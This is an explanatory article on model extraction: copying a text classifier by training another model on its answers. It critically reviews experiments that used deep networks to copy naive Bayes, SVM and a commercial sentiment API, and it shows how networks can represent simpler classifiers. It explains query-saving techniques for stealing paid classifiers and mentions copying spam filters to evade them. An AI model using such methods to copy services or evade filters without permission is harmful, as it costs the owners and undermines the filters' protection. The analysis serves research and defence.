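# Copying a classifier with a different kind of model: why deep networks can imitate simpler classifiers and when the reverse fails

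## Copying a classifier through its answers: the basic ideas

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "legitimate". Machine learning produces classifiers by fitting a model to examples whose classes people already know. Companies often keep a trained classifier's internals secret and sell access through an interface that returns a class for each input a customer submits. The customer can use these inputs and answers to train a second classifier, which then reproduces the original's behaviour more or less closely. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. Distillation is the broader term for training one model to reproduce another's outputs, often with the owner's consent and sometimes with full access to the original.

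The copy can be a different kind of model from the original. In 2017 text-classification experiments, a deep neural network closely copied two simpler kinds of classifier, but the simpler kinds failed to copy a deep network. How far this asymmetry extends depends on what counts as a close copy, and on whether a bad copy results from the kind of model or from how it was trained.

### The victim, the queries and the copy

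The victim is the classifier that someone wants to copy, and the copy is the model they train on the victim's answers. Other papers call the victim the target, oracle, secret model or mentor, and the copy the substitute, surrogate, knockoff, clone or student (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*).

1. The copier gathers inputs, either real ones of the kind the victim handles or artificial ones drawn at random.
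2. The copier sends each input to the victim (a query) and records the answer.
3. The copier picks a kind of model and trains it on the recorded pairs, treating the victim's answers as the correct classes.

We write t for the victim and s for the copy. After n queries the copier has the pairs (x₁, t(x₁)), …, (xₙ, t(xₙ)). The list doesn't include the true classes, so if the victim labels a football report as politics, the report has that label in the copier's training data too.

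Some classifier interfaces return only the predicted class. Many also return a score or probability for each class, which gives the copier far more information per query. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that commercial services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned such scores, and that Google let model owners charge other users from $0.50 per 1,000 queries. One motive for copying a classifier is to avoid those charges. Another is to evade the classifier, since a spammer with a good copy of a spam filter can test messages against it in private.

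Owners also copy their own classifiers. In *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019) considered a company that has lost the training data or needs a model its staff can interpret. They assumed that the company queries the classifier with artificial inputs and sees only the labels it returns. They expected the copy to be a different kind of model, since the purpose of copying is to gain the properties of the new kind.

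### The kinds of model

These models can only handle text once it has been converted to numbers. The bag-of-words method fixes a vocabulary of m words and turns each document into a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where xᵢ counts how often word i occurs. The list doesn't record word order, so "The court overruled the minister" and "the minister overruled the court" become the same list, and any classifier that works from the list must put both in the same class.

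Naive Bayes uses the training documents to estimate how common each class is and how common each word is within each class. It naively assumes that words occur independently given the class, and assigns a new document to the class c with the highest log P(c) + Σ xᵢ log P(word i | c).

Logistic regression gives every feature a weight, computes the sum w·x + b, and converts it to a probability with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The predicted class changes at the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, a flat surface in the space of inputs.

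A linear support vector machine (SVM) also separates two classes with a hyperplane, but it is trained to find the hyperplane farthest from the nearest training points. A kernel SVM can draw curved boundaries because it scores an input by its similarity to stored training points. With the common radial basis function kernel, the similarity of x and x′ is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), and a larger γ allows a more intricate boundary.

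A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether the word "goal" occurs, until it reaches a leaf labelled with a class. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and assigns each new input the majority class among the k closest.

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers a from the layer before it, computes Aa + b with its own weights A and offsets b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer produces a score for each class. A network is usually called deep if it has at least two hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples, but it is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

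A model family is the set of all functions that one kind of model can compute once settings such as the kernel or the number and width of the layers are fixed. Training picks one of these functions. With two classes and the same features, logistic regression and the linear SVM share a family because each can realise any hyperplane. They differ only in which hyperplane training selects.

### What counts as a good copy

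Task accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly by the true labels. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of test inputs on which copy and victim give the same class, right or wrong. Disagreement is one minus agreement:

d(s, t) = P[s(x) ≠ t(x)], with x drawn from the distribution of test inputs.

Ten invented documents show how far apart accuracy and agreement can lie.

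| Document | True class | Victim | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sport | sport | sport | sport |
| 2 | sport | sport | sport | sport |
| 3 | sport | politics | sport | politics |
| 4 | sport | politics | sport | politics |
| 5 | sport | sport | politics | sport |
| 6 | politics | politics | politics | politics |
| 7 | politics | politics | politics | politics |
| 8 | politics | sport | politics | sport |
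| 9 | politics | politics | sport | politics |
| 10 | politics | politics | politics | sport |
| Task accuracy | | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Agreement with victim | | | 50% | 90% |

Copy A is right on all three items the victim gets wrong, but wrong on two that the victim gets right, so it disagrees with the victim five times. Copy B repeats the victim's three mistakes and adds one of its own, so it disagrees only once. A is therefore the better news sorter, but B is better for predicting what the victim will do.

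The two measures still constrain each other. Wherever copy and victim disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. It also cannot be less than the difference between those rates. In the table, these limits put the disagreement between A and the victim between 10% and 50%, and the actual figure is at the upper end. When both models are very accurate, the limits are tight and agreement is high however the copy was trained. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The models with 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither was trained on the other's answers, while those with 55% and 95% can agree on at most 60%.

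A raw agreement figure therefore needs a baseline. One option is a correction for chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, analyse a measure that compares how often two classifiers are jointly right or jointly wrong with how often independent classifiers of the same accuracies would be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Independent classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% would both be right or both be wrong on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of inputs. Copy A matches the victim in this way on only 50%, so its κ is about −0.32, while copy B's is about 0.78. Stanton and colleagues measured a baseline more directly by training another copy, with the same procedure, on the answers of an unrelated victim. In their image experiments, these unrelated copies often agreed with the original victim nearly as well as the real copies did,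 which means that much of the agreement came from both models being good at the task.

Agreement also depends on which inputs the tester uses. Tramèr and colleagues used 1,112 queries to copy a small neural network trained on census records. The copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of held-out records, but on only 94.3% of points spread evenly over the input space.

The strictest standard is functional equivalence, where s(x) = t(x) for every input, which implies full agreement under any distribution of inputs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that it is also the most that queries can establish about a ReLU network, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes none of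 the network's answers. Even when the weights of two networks are known, deciding whether they are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, so for all but small networks people measure agreement on a sample of inputs instead.

### Two reasons why a copy disagrees

Suppose a linear copy disagrees with its victim on 11% of inputs. Perhaps no linear classifier could do better. Or perhaps a linear classifier with 2% disagreement exists and the copier failed to find it. Let S be the copy's family. The disagreement then splits into two parts:

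d(s, t) = min over s′ in S of d(s′, t) + remainder.

The approximation gap is the smallest disagreement that any member of the family could reach, and more queries cannot reduce it. The rest of the copy's disagreement is the learning error. Unceta and colleagues call a large approximation gap capacity error, and give the example of a logistic regression that has to copy a curved boundary. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) uses this split to define "agnostic" distillation, which succeeds if, with high probability, the copy's disagreement exceeds that of the best member of its family by no more than a chosen ε.

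Learning error has two sources of its own, and a short derivation separates them. Let d̂ stand for disagreement measured on the n queried inputs only, and let s* be the best member of the family. Let ε now be the largest difference between d̂ and d for any member, and let o be the amount by which training missed the lowest d̂ available. If the queries come from the same distribution as the test inputs, then

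d(s, t) ≤ d̂(s, t) + ε ≤ d̂(s*, t) + o + ε ≤ d(s*, t) + o + 2ε.

More queries reduce ε, and better training reduces o. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this bound for neural networks and calls the three parts approximation, optimization and statistical error.

Ordinary learning usually has a further source of error, because the true labels contain noise that no classifier can predict. A victim that always gives the same answer to the same input has no such noise, so any disagreement comes from the copy's model family or the copier's procedure. There is still a trade-off between the two. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that, in learning generally, people commonly associate a larger family with a smaller approximation error and a larger estimation error, which is the part that comes from having limited data. By that reasoning, a big network should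 be able to represent a good copy easily, but that copy should be harder to find.

This can happen even when the gap is exactly zero. Statuto, Unceta and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Scalable and Efficient Iterative Method for Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* that if the victim belongs to the copy's family, some member of that family matches every recorded answer on any set of queries. Stanton and colleagues tested whether training finds such a match. They trained a ResNet-20, an image network with 20 layers, on another ResNet-20's full class scores for CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. The two networks agreed on about 77% of test images. In a variant of the experiment, the copy and victim agreed on only 79% of the training images, rising to 83% after 5,000 passes through the data. When the copy started from a blend of random weights and 37.5% of the victim's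 own weights, it reached nearly full agreement on the training images, so a close match existed that ordinary training from a random start had not found.

"Family S can imitate family T" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean only that the approximation gap is small, so that for each victim in T some member of S comes close. It may also mean that the learning error is small, so that a copier with a realistic number of queries and ordinary training will find such a member. The ResNet-20 family has no approximation gap when imitating itself, but the learning error in that experiment was rather large. The claim is also ambiguous about which members of T it covers. A family contains many strange functions that no one would ever train, and a claim about all of them is much stronger than a claim about the victims that occur in practice.

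### The grid of victims and copies

Measurements across several families fit naturally into a grid, with a column for each victim family and a row for each copy family. Each cell holds the agreement that the copier reached. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) makes a related comparison within and between families, covering neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours, but what it examines is whether inputs crafted to fool one model also fool another. For the three kinds of model in the 2017 text experiments, the claim looks like this:

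| Copy (row) / victim (column) | Naive Bayes | SVM | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | control | no claim | poor |
| SVM | no claim | control | poor |
| Deep network | close | close | control |

The claimed asymmetry concerns cells off the diagonal, where the victim and the copy come from different families (mismatched copying). A cell and its mirror image differ in which classifier stays fixed and which family the copier searches. The measure cannot cause the asymmetry, because disagreement is symmetric: d(s, t) = d(t, s) for any two classifiers.

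Comparing an SVM's copy of a network with a network's copy of an SVM changes the victim as well as the copy, so any difference may simply mean that the network is harder for any model to copy. Matched copying, where victim and copy share a family, provides a control, and these cases lie on the diagonal. Suppose an SVM reaches 70% agreement with a network. If a second network, given the same queries, reaches 72%, the SVM's family explains little of the disagreement, but if the second network reaches 98%, the SVM's family is probably the cause. The useful comparison is therefore between copies in the same column, where the victim and the queries are held constant.

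The control will not necessarily show 100% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues copied every two-class logistic regression model they tried with no disagreements, using the scores it returned and 41 queries on average. They studied only matched copying and left the mismatched case as an open problem. Agreement can be lower when the victim is a network. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the copier had the victim's complete training data and training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the victim on only 93.4% of inputs, a shortfall attributed to randomness in the training of both networks. A simpler model that reached 90% agreement with such a victim would be close to the practical ceiling, whatever its approximation gap.

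## The text-classification experiments

Shi, Sagduyu and Grushin reported the asymmetry in *How to Steal a Machine Learning Classifier with Deep Learning* (2017), a five-page conference paper. They set out to show that someone who knows nothing about a classifier's type, structure or parameters can still reproduce it by training a deep network on the labels it assigns. Schmidl describes the experiment in *Approximating Black-Box Deep Neural Networks using Active Learning as a Proxy Measurement* (2021), a master's thesis from Radboud University, and Oliynyk and colleagues list its main figures in their 2023 survey.

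### Copying two news classifiers

Shi, Sagduyu and Grushin took documents from Reuters-21578, a standard collection of 21,578 newswire stories, and split them in half. They sent stories from the first half to the victim, recorded the label it returned for each, and trained a deep network on these stories and labels. They then gave the second half to both the victim and the copy and counted the stories that the two labeled differently. They did this with a naive Bayes victim and with an SVM victim.

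Schmidl reports that with 859 training stories, the network disagreed with naive Bayes on about 2.10% of the test stories and with the SVM on about 2.56%. Disagreement fell as the number of training stories rose. Oliynyk and colleagues give the same results as agreement rates (97.9% and 97.44%) and add that the original classifiers' accuracy on the task ranged from 85.56% to 96.51%.

Judging by these percentages, the experiment probably used 859 stories for training and another 859 for testing, about 8% of the Reuters collection in total. In a test set of 859 stories, 18 mismatches make 2.10% and 22 make 2.56%, and the two accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of stories, 735 and 829. With a test set of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the mismatch rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.3% for naive Bayes and from 1.7% to 3.9% for the SVM. The two classifiers differ by four mismatches,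 far too few to show that one is easier to copy.

A copy that ignored the text and always gave the victim's most common label would probably have done worse than the network. It would disagree with the victim on a share 1 − p of the stories, where p is the share to which the victim gives that label. Neither account reports p, but the constant answer would match the network only if p were around 97%, and a test that lopsided would be an odd choice for an experiment on sorting news.

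Some of the agreement between a copy and its victim may come from both getting the topic right, rather than from imitation. The victims' accuracies help separate the two, although Oliynyk and colleagues report them only as a range, without saying which victim had which. Suppose naive Bayes had the lower figure and the SVM the higher one. Naive Bayes then got 124 of the 859 test stories wrong. Its copy disagreed with it on only 18 stories, so the copy must have learned to repeat at least 106 of those mistakes, with the same wrong labels. A network that had simply learned the true topics, and got 30 stories wrong, would have disagreed with naive Bayes on at least 94.

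The SVM result is weaker evidence. On the same assumption, the SVM made only 30 mistakes. The copy disagreed with it on 22 stories, so it may have repeated as few as eight of those mistakes. An equally accurate network trained without querying the SVM would have disagreed with it on at most 60 stories, or 7%, and possibly far fewer. The experiment needed a baseline network trained on the true labels, but neither account mentions one.

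It would also help to know which stories the victims were trained on. If the copier's queries were those same stories, the victims would mostly have returned the correct labels, because classifiers tend to do well on their own training examples. The copier would then have seen few of the victims' mistakes and would have been learning the original task almost directly.

### The reverse direction

The claim that simpler models cannot copy a deep network has much less support. Schmidl writes that such copying is not possible. Oliynyk and colleagues report only that the experiment was run in both directions and that the more complex model made the better copy. An SVM that agreed with a network on 93% of stories would be consistent with Oliynyk and colleagues' account but hardly with Schmidl's.

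Neither account gives a disagreement figure for the reverse direction. They also don't describe the features, the number of topics, the size of the network or the SVM's kernel, all of which affect how well a simple copy could do. The survey's table can mislead readers about the reverse direction because it lists the network among the victims, and naive Bayes and the SVM among the copies, next to an agreement range of 97.44% to 97.9%. Both numbers come from using the network to copy naive Bayes and the SVM.

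The accuracies put some limits on how badly an SVM could have failed to copy the network. Suppose again that the SVM was right on 96.51% of the test stories when trained on true labels, and that the network was equally accurate as the victim. The two could then disagree on at most 7% of stories, even with the SVM trained without any of the network's labels. For an SVM copy to fail badly, either the network must have been a much worse news classifier than the SVM, or the SVM must have learned much less from the network's labels than from the true ones. Otherwise, the reported failure was a shortfall of only a few percentage points.

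The same arithmetic does predict a poor copy for naive Bayes. If its accuracy on true labels was 85.56% and the network's was 96.51%, a naive Bayes classifier trained on true labels would disagree with the network on at least 10.9% of stories. An accurate network's labels are nearly the true labels, so a naive Bayes copy trained on them would probably disagree with the network about as often. But this would show only that naive Bayes was the weaker classifier for this task, which comparing the two accuracies would have shown without any copying.

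Schmidl links the asymmetry to universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough feedforward network can approximate any continuous function. The theorem may help explain why the network could copy the other two classifiers, but it doesn't explain why they could not copy the network.

Neither account mentions training a second network on the first network's answers as a control. That copy might also have disagreed with the first network quite often, as Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 copy did with its original. The missing control matters more here than in the forward direction, where disagreement of 2% leaves little to explain. *Transferability in Machine Learning* had already included matched pairs a year earlier.

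Gaps like these are common in research on copying. For *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and recorded whether each paper tested copies with the victim's architecture, a different one, or both. Some papers did not give enough information to tell. Only a small fraction of the attacks had been tested under conditions similar enough to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues also found work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

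### A live service with an unknown model

In *Active Deep Learning Attacks under Strict Rate Limitations for Online API Calls* (2018), Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues copied a commercial classifier, an online DatumBox service that labels text as subjective or objective. Shi and Sagduyu had also co-written the 2017 paper. A free DatumBox account allowed 1,000 calls a day. The team collected labels for 10,000 tweets, which takes ten days at that rate, and used half for training and half for testing.

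They represented each tweet by how often it contained each of the 2,000 most frequent words. The copy was a feedforward network with two hidden layers of 60 units, and had roughly 124,000 weights and offsets to fit to 5,000 examples. They measured disagreement separately for each class: d₁ is the share of tweets the service labelled subjective that the copy labelled objective, and d₂ is the share of tweets the service labelled objective that the copy labelled subjective. They tuned the copy to minimize the larger of the two, and reached d₁ = 12.82% and d₂ = 12.88%.

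The overall disagreement is an average of the two, weighted by how common the classes are:

d(s, t) = p₁d₁ + (1 − p₁)d₂,

where p₁ is the share of test tweets that the service labels subjective. Here it must lie between 12.82% and 12.88%, whatever p₁ is. This is several times the disagreement in the Reuters experiment, although the copier had almost six times as many labelled examples.

The service receives the whole tweet, while the copy receives only counts of 2,000 words, which leave out word order and rarer words. Some of the 12.9% could therefore be an approximation gap caused by the choice of features rather than by the network. An SVM or naive Bayes copy using the same features would have had that gap too.

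Since ten days of queries is slow and conspicuous, Shi and colleagues also tried to manage with fewer. They trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 10 units, on 100 labelled tweets and tested it on another 100. They then improved it by active learning, which means letting the current copy help choose the next queries:

1. The copier runs new, unlabelled tweets through the copy, which gives each a score.
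2. The copier sends the service only those tweets whose scores fall close to the threshold between the two classes, where the copy is least certain.
3. The copier adds the answers to the training data and trains the copy again.

The selection was not very strict, since the copier sent about half of the candidate tweets to the service (224 of 500, and 1,007 of 2,000). For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained other copies on equal numbers of randomly chosen tweets.

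The published percentages fit a test set of 74 subjective and 26 objective tweets, from which the number of mismatches follows.

| Training tweets | Uncertain tweets added: worst class | Mismatches in 100 | Random tweets added: worst class | Mismatches in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (starting point) | 33.78% | 33 | 33.78% | 33 |
| 324 | 28.38% | 28 | 31.08% | 31 |
| 679 | 24.32% | 24 | 30.77% | 30 |
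| 1,107 | 19.23% | 19 | 31.08% | 31 |

A program that always answered "subjective" would have disagreed with the service on 26 of these 100 tweets. The first copy and every copy trained on random tweets disagreed with it more often than that. Only the two larger active-learning copies did better than the constant answer.

The copies look better on the worst-class measure. Always answering "subjective" makes d₂ 100%. A guesser that ignores the tweet and answers "objective" with probability q has d₁ = q and d₂ = 1 − q, so the larger of the two is always at least 50%. Every copy in the table stays below that. The fair baseline depends on what the copy is for. A constant answer is useless for finding the rare objective tweets, but it would have predicted the service's output on ordinary tweets better than most of these networks did.

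The numbers are also rather noisy. The test included only 26 objective tweets, so a single tweet moves d₂ by almost four percentage points. The largest gain from active learning, 19 mismatches against 31, is about as large a difference as chance could plausibly produce between two equally good copies. Shi and colleagues also chose the network's settings by how well they performed on the test tweets. That probably does little harm with 5,000 test tweets, but with 100 it can make a copy look noticeably better than it is. The advantage of active learning grows steadily as more tweets are added, which is some evidence that the advantage is real, but all the copies were tested on the same 100 tweets, so any peculiarities of those tweets could affect every result.

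### Adding synthetic tweets

A year later, the same team tried another way to reduce the number of queries. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data* (2019), Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues again used the DatumBox service, with 6,000 tweets. They removed links, punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") and kept counts of the 1,000 most frequent remaining words. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 30 units on 3,000 of the tweets, and its labels differed from the service's on 25.80% of the other 3,000.

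That is twice the disagreement of the year before, and the smaller training set may not fully explain it. The new copy also had half as many features and a smaller network. Removing stop words may have hurt too, since standard stop-word lists often include "I" and "my", which are plausible signs of a subjective tweet.

With only 100 labelled tweets, a network with three hidden layers of 50 units disagreed with the service on 45.00% of a 500-tweet test set. To improve it, Shi and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers and a chosen label into an artificial list of word features. The discriminator classifies lists as real or artificial, and the generator learns to produce lists that the discriminator classifies as real. Shi and colleagues then added the artificial examples, with their labels, to the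 real ones and trained the copy on both.

Fifty artificial examples reduced disagreement from 45.00% to 31.20%, and 100 reduced it to 27.40%. Disagreement was 29.00% with 150 examples, 28.40% with 200 and 31.80% with 300. Shi and colleagues concluded that too many artificial examples do harm, because some carry labels that the service would not have given. They may be right, but with only 500 test tweets, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the results cannot establish which number of examples is best, or even that a best number exists.

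They also pointed out that 27.40% is only 1.6 points worse than the result with 3,000 real tweets. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different test sets and differently shaped networks. The small gap is still surprising, because the generator never queries the service. It works from the same 100 answers, so its output adds no new information about how the service labels tweets. The improvement must come from better use of the answers the copier already had.

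This suggests that the first copy was badly trained and that its 45% disagreement was a poor measure of how well a copy can do with 100 answers. The percentages imply that the service labelled 305 of the 500 test tweets subjective, so always answering "subjective" would have disagreed with it on only 39%. The first copy had about 55,000 weights and offsets to set from 100 examples, and a very large number of different settings would have fitted those examples equally well. In the terms used earlier, its disagreement was largely learning error, and changing the training data removed much of it without any more queries.

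### Why the service cannot settle the question of families

DatumBox did not disclose what kind of model it used. Shi and colleagues mention naive Bayes, an SVM and a more sophisticated neural network as possibilities. The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues describes the victim in the active-learning study as a feedforward network, but its table leaves the victim's type blank, and the 2018 paper gives no evidence of what it was. These experiments were matched copying if the service ran a neural network. If it ran naive Bayes, they were mismatched copying, and their results were far worse than those for naive Bayes on the Reuters stories. Because either is possible, the DatumBox results are not evidence that a network can copy a classifier from another family.

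The experiments could still have shown which kind of copy works best on a fixed victim. The team had thousands of recorded answers and could have trained a naive Bayes or SVM copy on them without another call to the victim, but it reported only neural-network copies. The 2019 paper notes that deep learning needs significantly more data than naive Bayes or SVMs, so with 100 labelled tweets, one of the simpler models might well have made a better copy.

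## How a network can compute what simpler classifiers compute

A network can copy naive Bayes closely only if some setting of its weights makes it behave like naive Bayes. For each of the simpler families, we can write down such a setting and count the units it needs. These constructions concern the approximation gap, and they don't show that a copier who trains on the victim's answers will end up with those weights.

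### Naive Bayes and linear SVMs

Naive Bayes multiplies probabilities, but taking logarithms turns the product into the sum given earlier. After training, the logarithms are fixed numbers, so each class's score is a weighted sum of word counts plus an offset, which is what a network layer computes. The weight from word w to output c is log P(w | c), and the offset is log P(c). Classification networks usually end with the softmax function, which turns scores z₁, …, z_C into probabilities e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k). Softmax turns these scores into the same class probabilities that naive Bayes gives. One layer with no hidden units can therefore reproduce the naive Bayes classifier exactly, as long as no word has probability zero in any class. A zero probability would require a weight of log 0, which is not finite. Implementations usually avoid zero probabilities by adding a small constant to the word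 counts during training.

With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities in the two classes, as Stanford NLP's *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* derives. Suppose business and farming stories are equally common. "Profit" has probability 0.04 in business stories and 0.01 in farming stories, "wheat" has the reverse, and every other word is equally likely in both. The weight of "profit" is then ln(0.04/0.01) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, the weight of "wheat" is −1.386, and all other weights and the offset are zero. A text with two occurrences of "profit" and one of "wheat" scores 2 × 1.386 − 1.386 = +1.386, so the classifier labels it business and gives that class a probability of σ(1.386) = 0.8.

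Stanford NLP also lists weights for a linear classifier that identifies Reuters stories about interest rates. "Prime" has weight 0.70 and "dlrs" (dollars) has −0.71, so the text "prime dlrs" scores −0.01 and falls just outside the class. A copy that gave "prime" a weight of 0.72 would put the text in the class. Even a copy from the right model family can therefore classify texts near the boundary differently from the original.

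A network can copy a linear SVM with a single unit that computes w·x + b. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, showed that w is a weighted sum of certain training examples, the support vectors. Computing this sum once gives one weight per feature, however many support vectors there are. For more than two classes, a common method trains one SVM per class and picks the class with the highest score, so the network needs one output unit per class. Another method trains an SVM for every pair of classes and picks the class with the most votes. To copy this, a network needs a hidden layer with one threshold unit per pair, which is 45 units for ten classes.

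The copier's features also have to match the victim's. Text classifiers often divide the word-count vector x by its length ‖x‖. The SVM's condition w·x/‖x‖ + b > 0 is then equivalent to w·x + b‖x‖ > 0, and ‖x‖ is not a linear function of the counts. A linear copy that uses raw counts therefore has an approximation gap unless b is zero.

A ReLU network with hidden layers can still represent every two-class linear classifier on its inputs, as long as every hidden layer has at least two units. Any score z equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so two ReLU units can carry it through a hidden layer. Later layers can pass both numbers along, since ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged.

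But a network doesn't need hidden layers to copy naive Bayes or a linear SVM when there are two classes. Logistic regression, which is a network with none, also has a zero approximation gap for both. If the SVM in the Reuters experiment was linear, logistic regression might have done as well as the deep network, so the network's close copies are little evidence about deep learning in particular. Explaining them wouldn't require the universal approximation theorem, which Schmidl appealed to.

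### Kernel SVMs

An SVM with a radial basis function kernel assigns the class by the sign of

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are the support vectors, yᵢ = ±1 are their classes and αᵢ are positive weights. Cortes and Vapnik described this kind of function as a two-layer network: the hidden layer compares the input with each support vector, and the output layer adds up the results. Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues (1996), in *Comparing Support Vector Machines with Gaussian Kernels to Radial Basis Function Classifiers*, trained such SVMs on 7,300 images of handwritten digits, one SVM to separate each digit from the rest. The SVM for the digit 1 had 104 support vectors and the one for 5 had 388. A network with that many radial basis units would reproduce each SVM exactly.

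Ordinary networks don't have radial basis units, so they have to approximate them. The squared distance can be expanded as

‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·xᵢ + ‖xᵢ‖².

The only nonlinear part is ‖x‖², a sum of squares of single features. A group of ReLU units that share a single input number can compute any curve made of connected straight segments, with roughly one unit per segment, so a first hidden layer can approximate the squares. A second hidden layer can approximate the exponential in the same way, with a separate group of units for each support vector.

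The digit images have 256 pixels with values from −1 to 1, and Schölkopf and colleagues set γ to 1/76.8. With 20 units per pixel and 20 per support vector, the network for the digit 5 would have 5,120 + 7,760 = 12,880 hidden units and would compute every similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, to within 0.02. The errors add up over the support vectors, so the copy could still disagree with the SVM where f(x) is close to zero. Using more units makes that region smaller. A good copy might need far fewer than 12,880 units, because it only has to match the SVM on images that look like digits.

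### Decision trees

In *Neural Random Forests*, Biau, Scornet and Welbl (2016) gave exact weights for turning a tree into a network, an idea they traced to work by Sethi and Brent around 1990. The network's units output +1 if their input is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

1. Each split gets one unit. For the test "is feature j at least α?", the unit computes xⱼ − α and outputs +1 for yes (the right branch) or −1 for no (the left).
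2. Each leaf gets one unit, connected to the ℓ splits on the path to that leaf. The weight is +1 where the path goes right and −1 where it goes left, and the offset is −ℓ + ½.
3. The output layer connects each leaf unit to the class of its leaf.

A full tree of depth three has seven splits and eight leaves, so a network needs 7 + 8 hidden units to compute it. Consider the leaf that an input reaches by going right, left and right. Its unit computes u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − 2.5, where the u's are the outputs of the three split units on that path. An input that reaches the leaf gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and an input that goes the other way at one of these splits gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The unit therefore acts as a logical AND, and for any input exactly one leaf unit outputs +1.

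Gradient training cannot adjust threshold units, because their output is flat everywhere except at the jump. For word counts, ReLU units can compute the same tests exactly. The difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 when a word is absent and 1 when it occurs at least once, and shifting both terms tests for any other whole-number threshold. A ReLU unit can also compute the AND, so a depth-three tree on word counts takes at most 22 ReLU units, 14 for the tests and 8 for the ANDs, and the approximation gap is zero.

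With continuous features, a common solution is to replace each jump with a steep but smooth curve. *TreePIN²* (Wang, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses sigmoid units to produce a value q between 0 and 1 for each condition, and combines it with the value h of the path so far using ReLU(h + q − 1). If every condition has a q of 0.9, the path's value is 0.8 after two conditions, 0.7 after three and zero after ten, at which point the leaf contributes nothing to the output. Steeper sigmoids reduce this loss, but they are almost flat away from the threshold, which makes them harder to train. A network that closely matches a tree therefore has weights at which training works badly, which might help explain why measured agreement between decision trees and their network copies has been poor.

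### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier looks nonlinear, but comparing two stored examples is a linear operation. The term ‖x‖² in the squared distance is the same for all of them, so the nearest example is the one with the largest value of

x·xᵢ − ½‖xᵢ‖².

A threshold unit can therefore compute which of two stored examples is closer to the input. With N examples, one hidden layer can make all N(N − 1)/2 comparisons. A second hidden layer has one unit per example, which switches on if fewer than k other examples are closer to the input, and the output layer counts the votes of these k neighbours. For a classifier that stored 859 news stories, this takes 368,511 units in the first hidden layer and 859 in the second.

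A deeper network can do this with far fewer units when k = 1, although depth doesn't save units for naive Bayes. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), the network can keep the larger of two scores using three ReLU units, two of which carry b forward. It can compare scores in pairs within each class, keeping the larger each time until one remains, and then compare the two classes' highest scores. For 859 stories and two classes, this takes about 2,600 units in ten hidden layers.

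The network's size has to grow with the number of stored examples. With k = 1, the classifier returns each stored example's own label, so an exact copy must do the same. According to *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Tasdighi Kalat, 2019), a network with one hidden layer of threshold units needs at least N/m units to separate N points in general position with m features. For 10,000 stored examples with 20 features and arbitrary labels, that is at least 500 units.

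### The universal approximation theorem

The constructions so far rely on knowing the victim's family. The universal approximation theorem covers victims of unknown type as well. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved a general version. Let K be a closed and bounded set of inputs, f a continuous function on K, and ε any positive number. Let g be the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that every hidden unit applies. Then there are a number of units N and weights such that

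|f(x) − Σ βⱼ g(wⱼ·x + θⱼ)| < ε for every x in K, with the sum running over j = 1, …, N.

This holds for every such f, K and ε if and only if g is not a polynomial. The theorem allows g to have jumps, within mild limits, so it covers threshold units as well as ReLU and the sigmoid.

The inputs have to be bounded. For example, a ReLU network with one input becomes a straight line far enough from zero, so it cannot approximate x² for all x. The offsets θⱼ also matter because, without them, a network with g(z) = sin z could only produce functions with f(−x) = −f(x), and could not approximate cos x.

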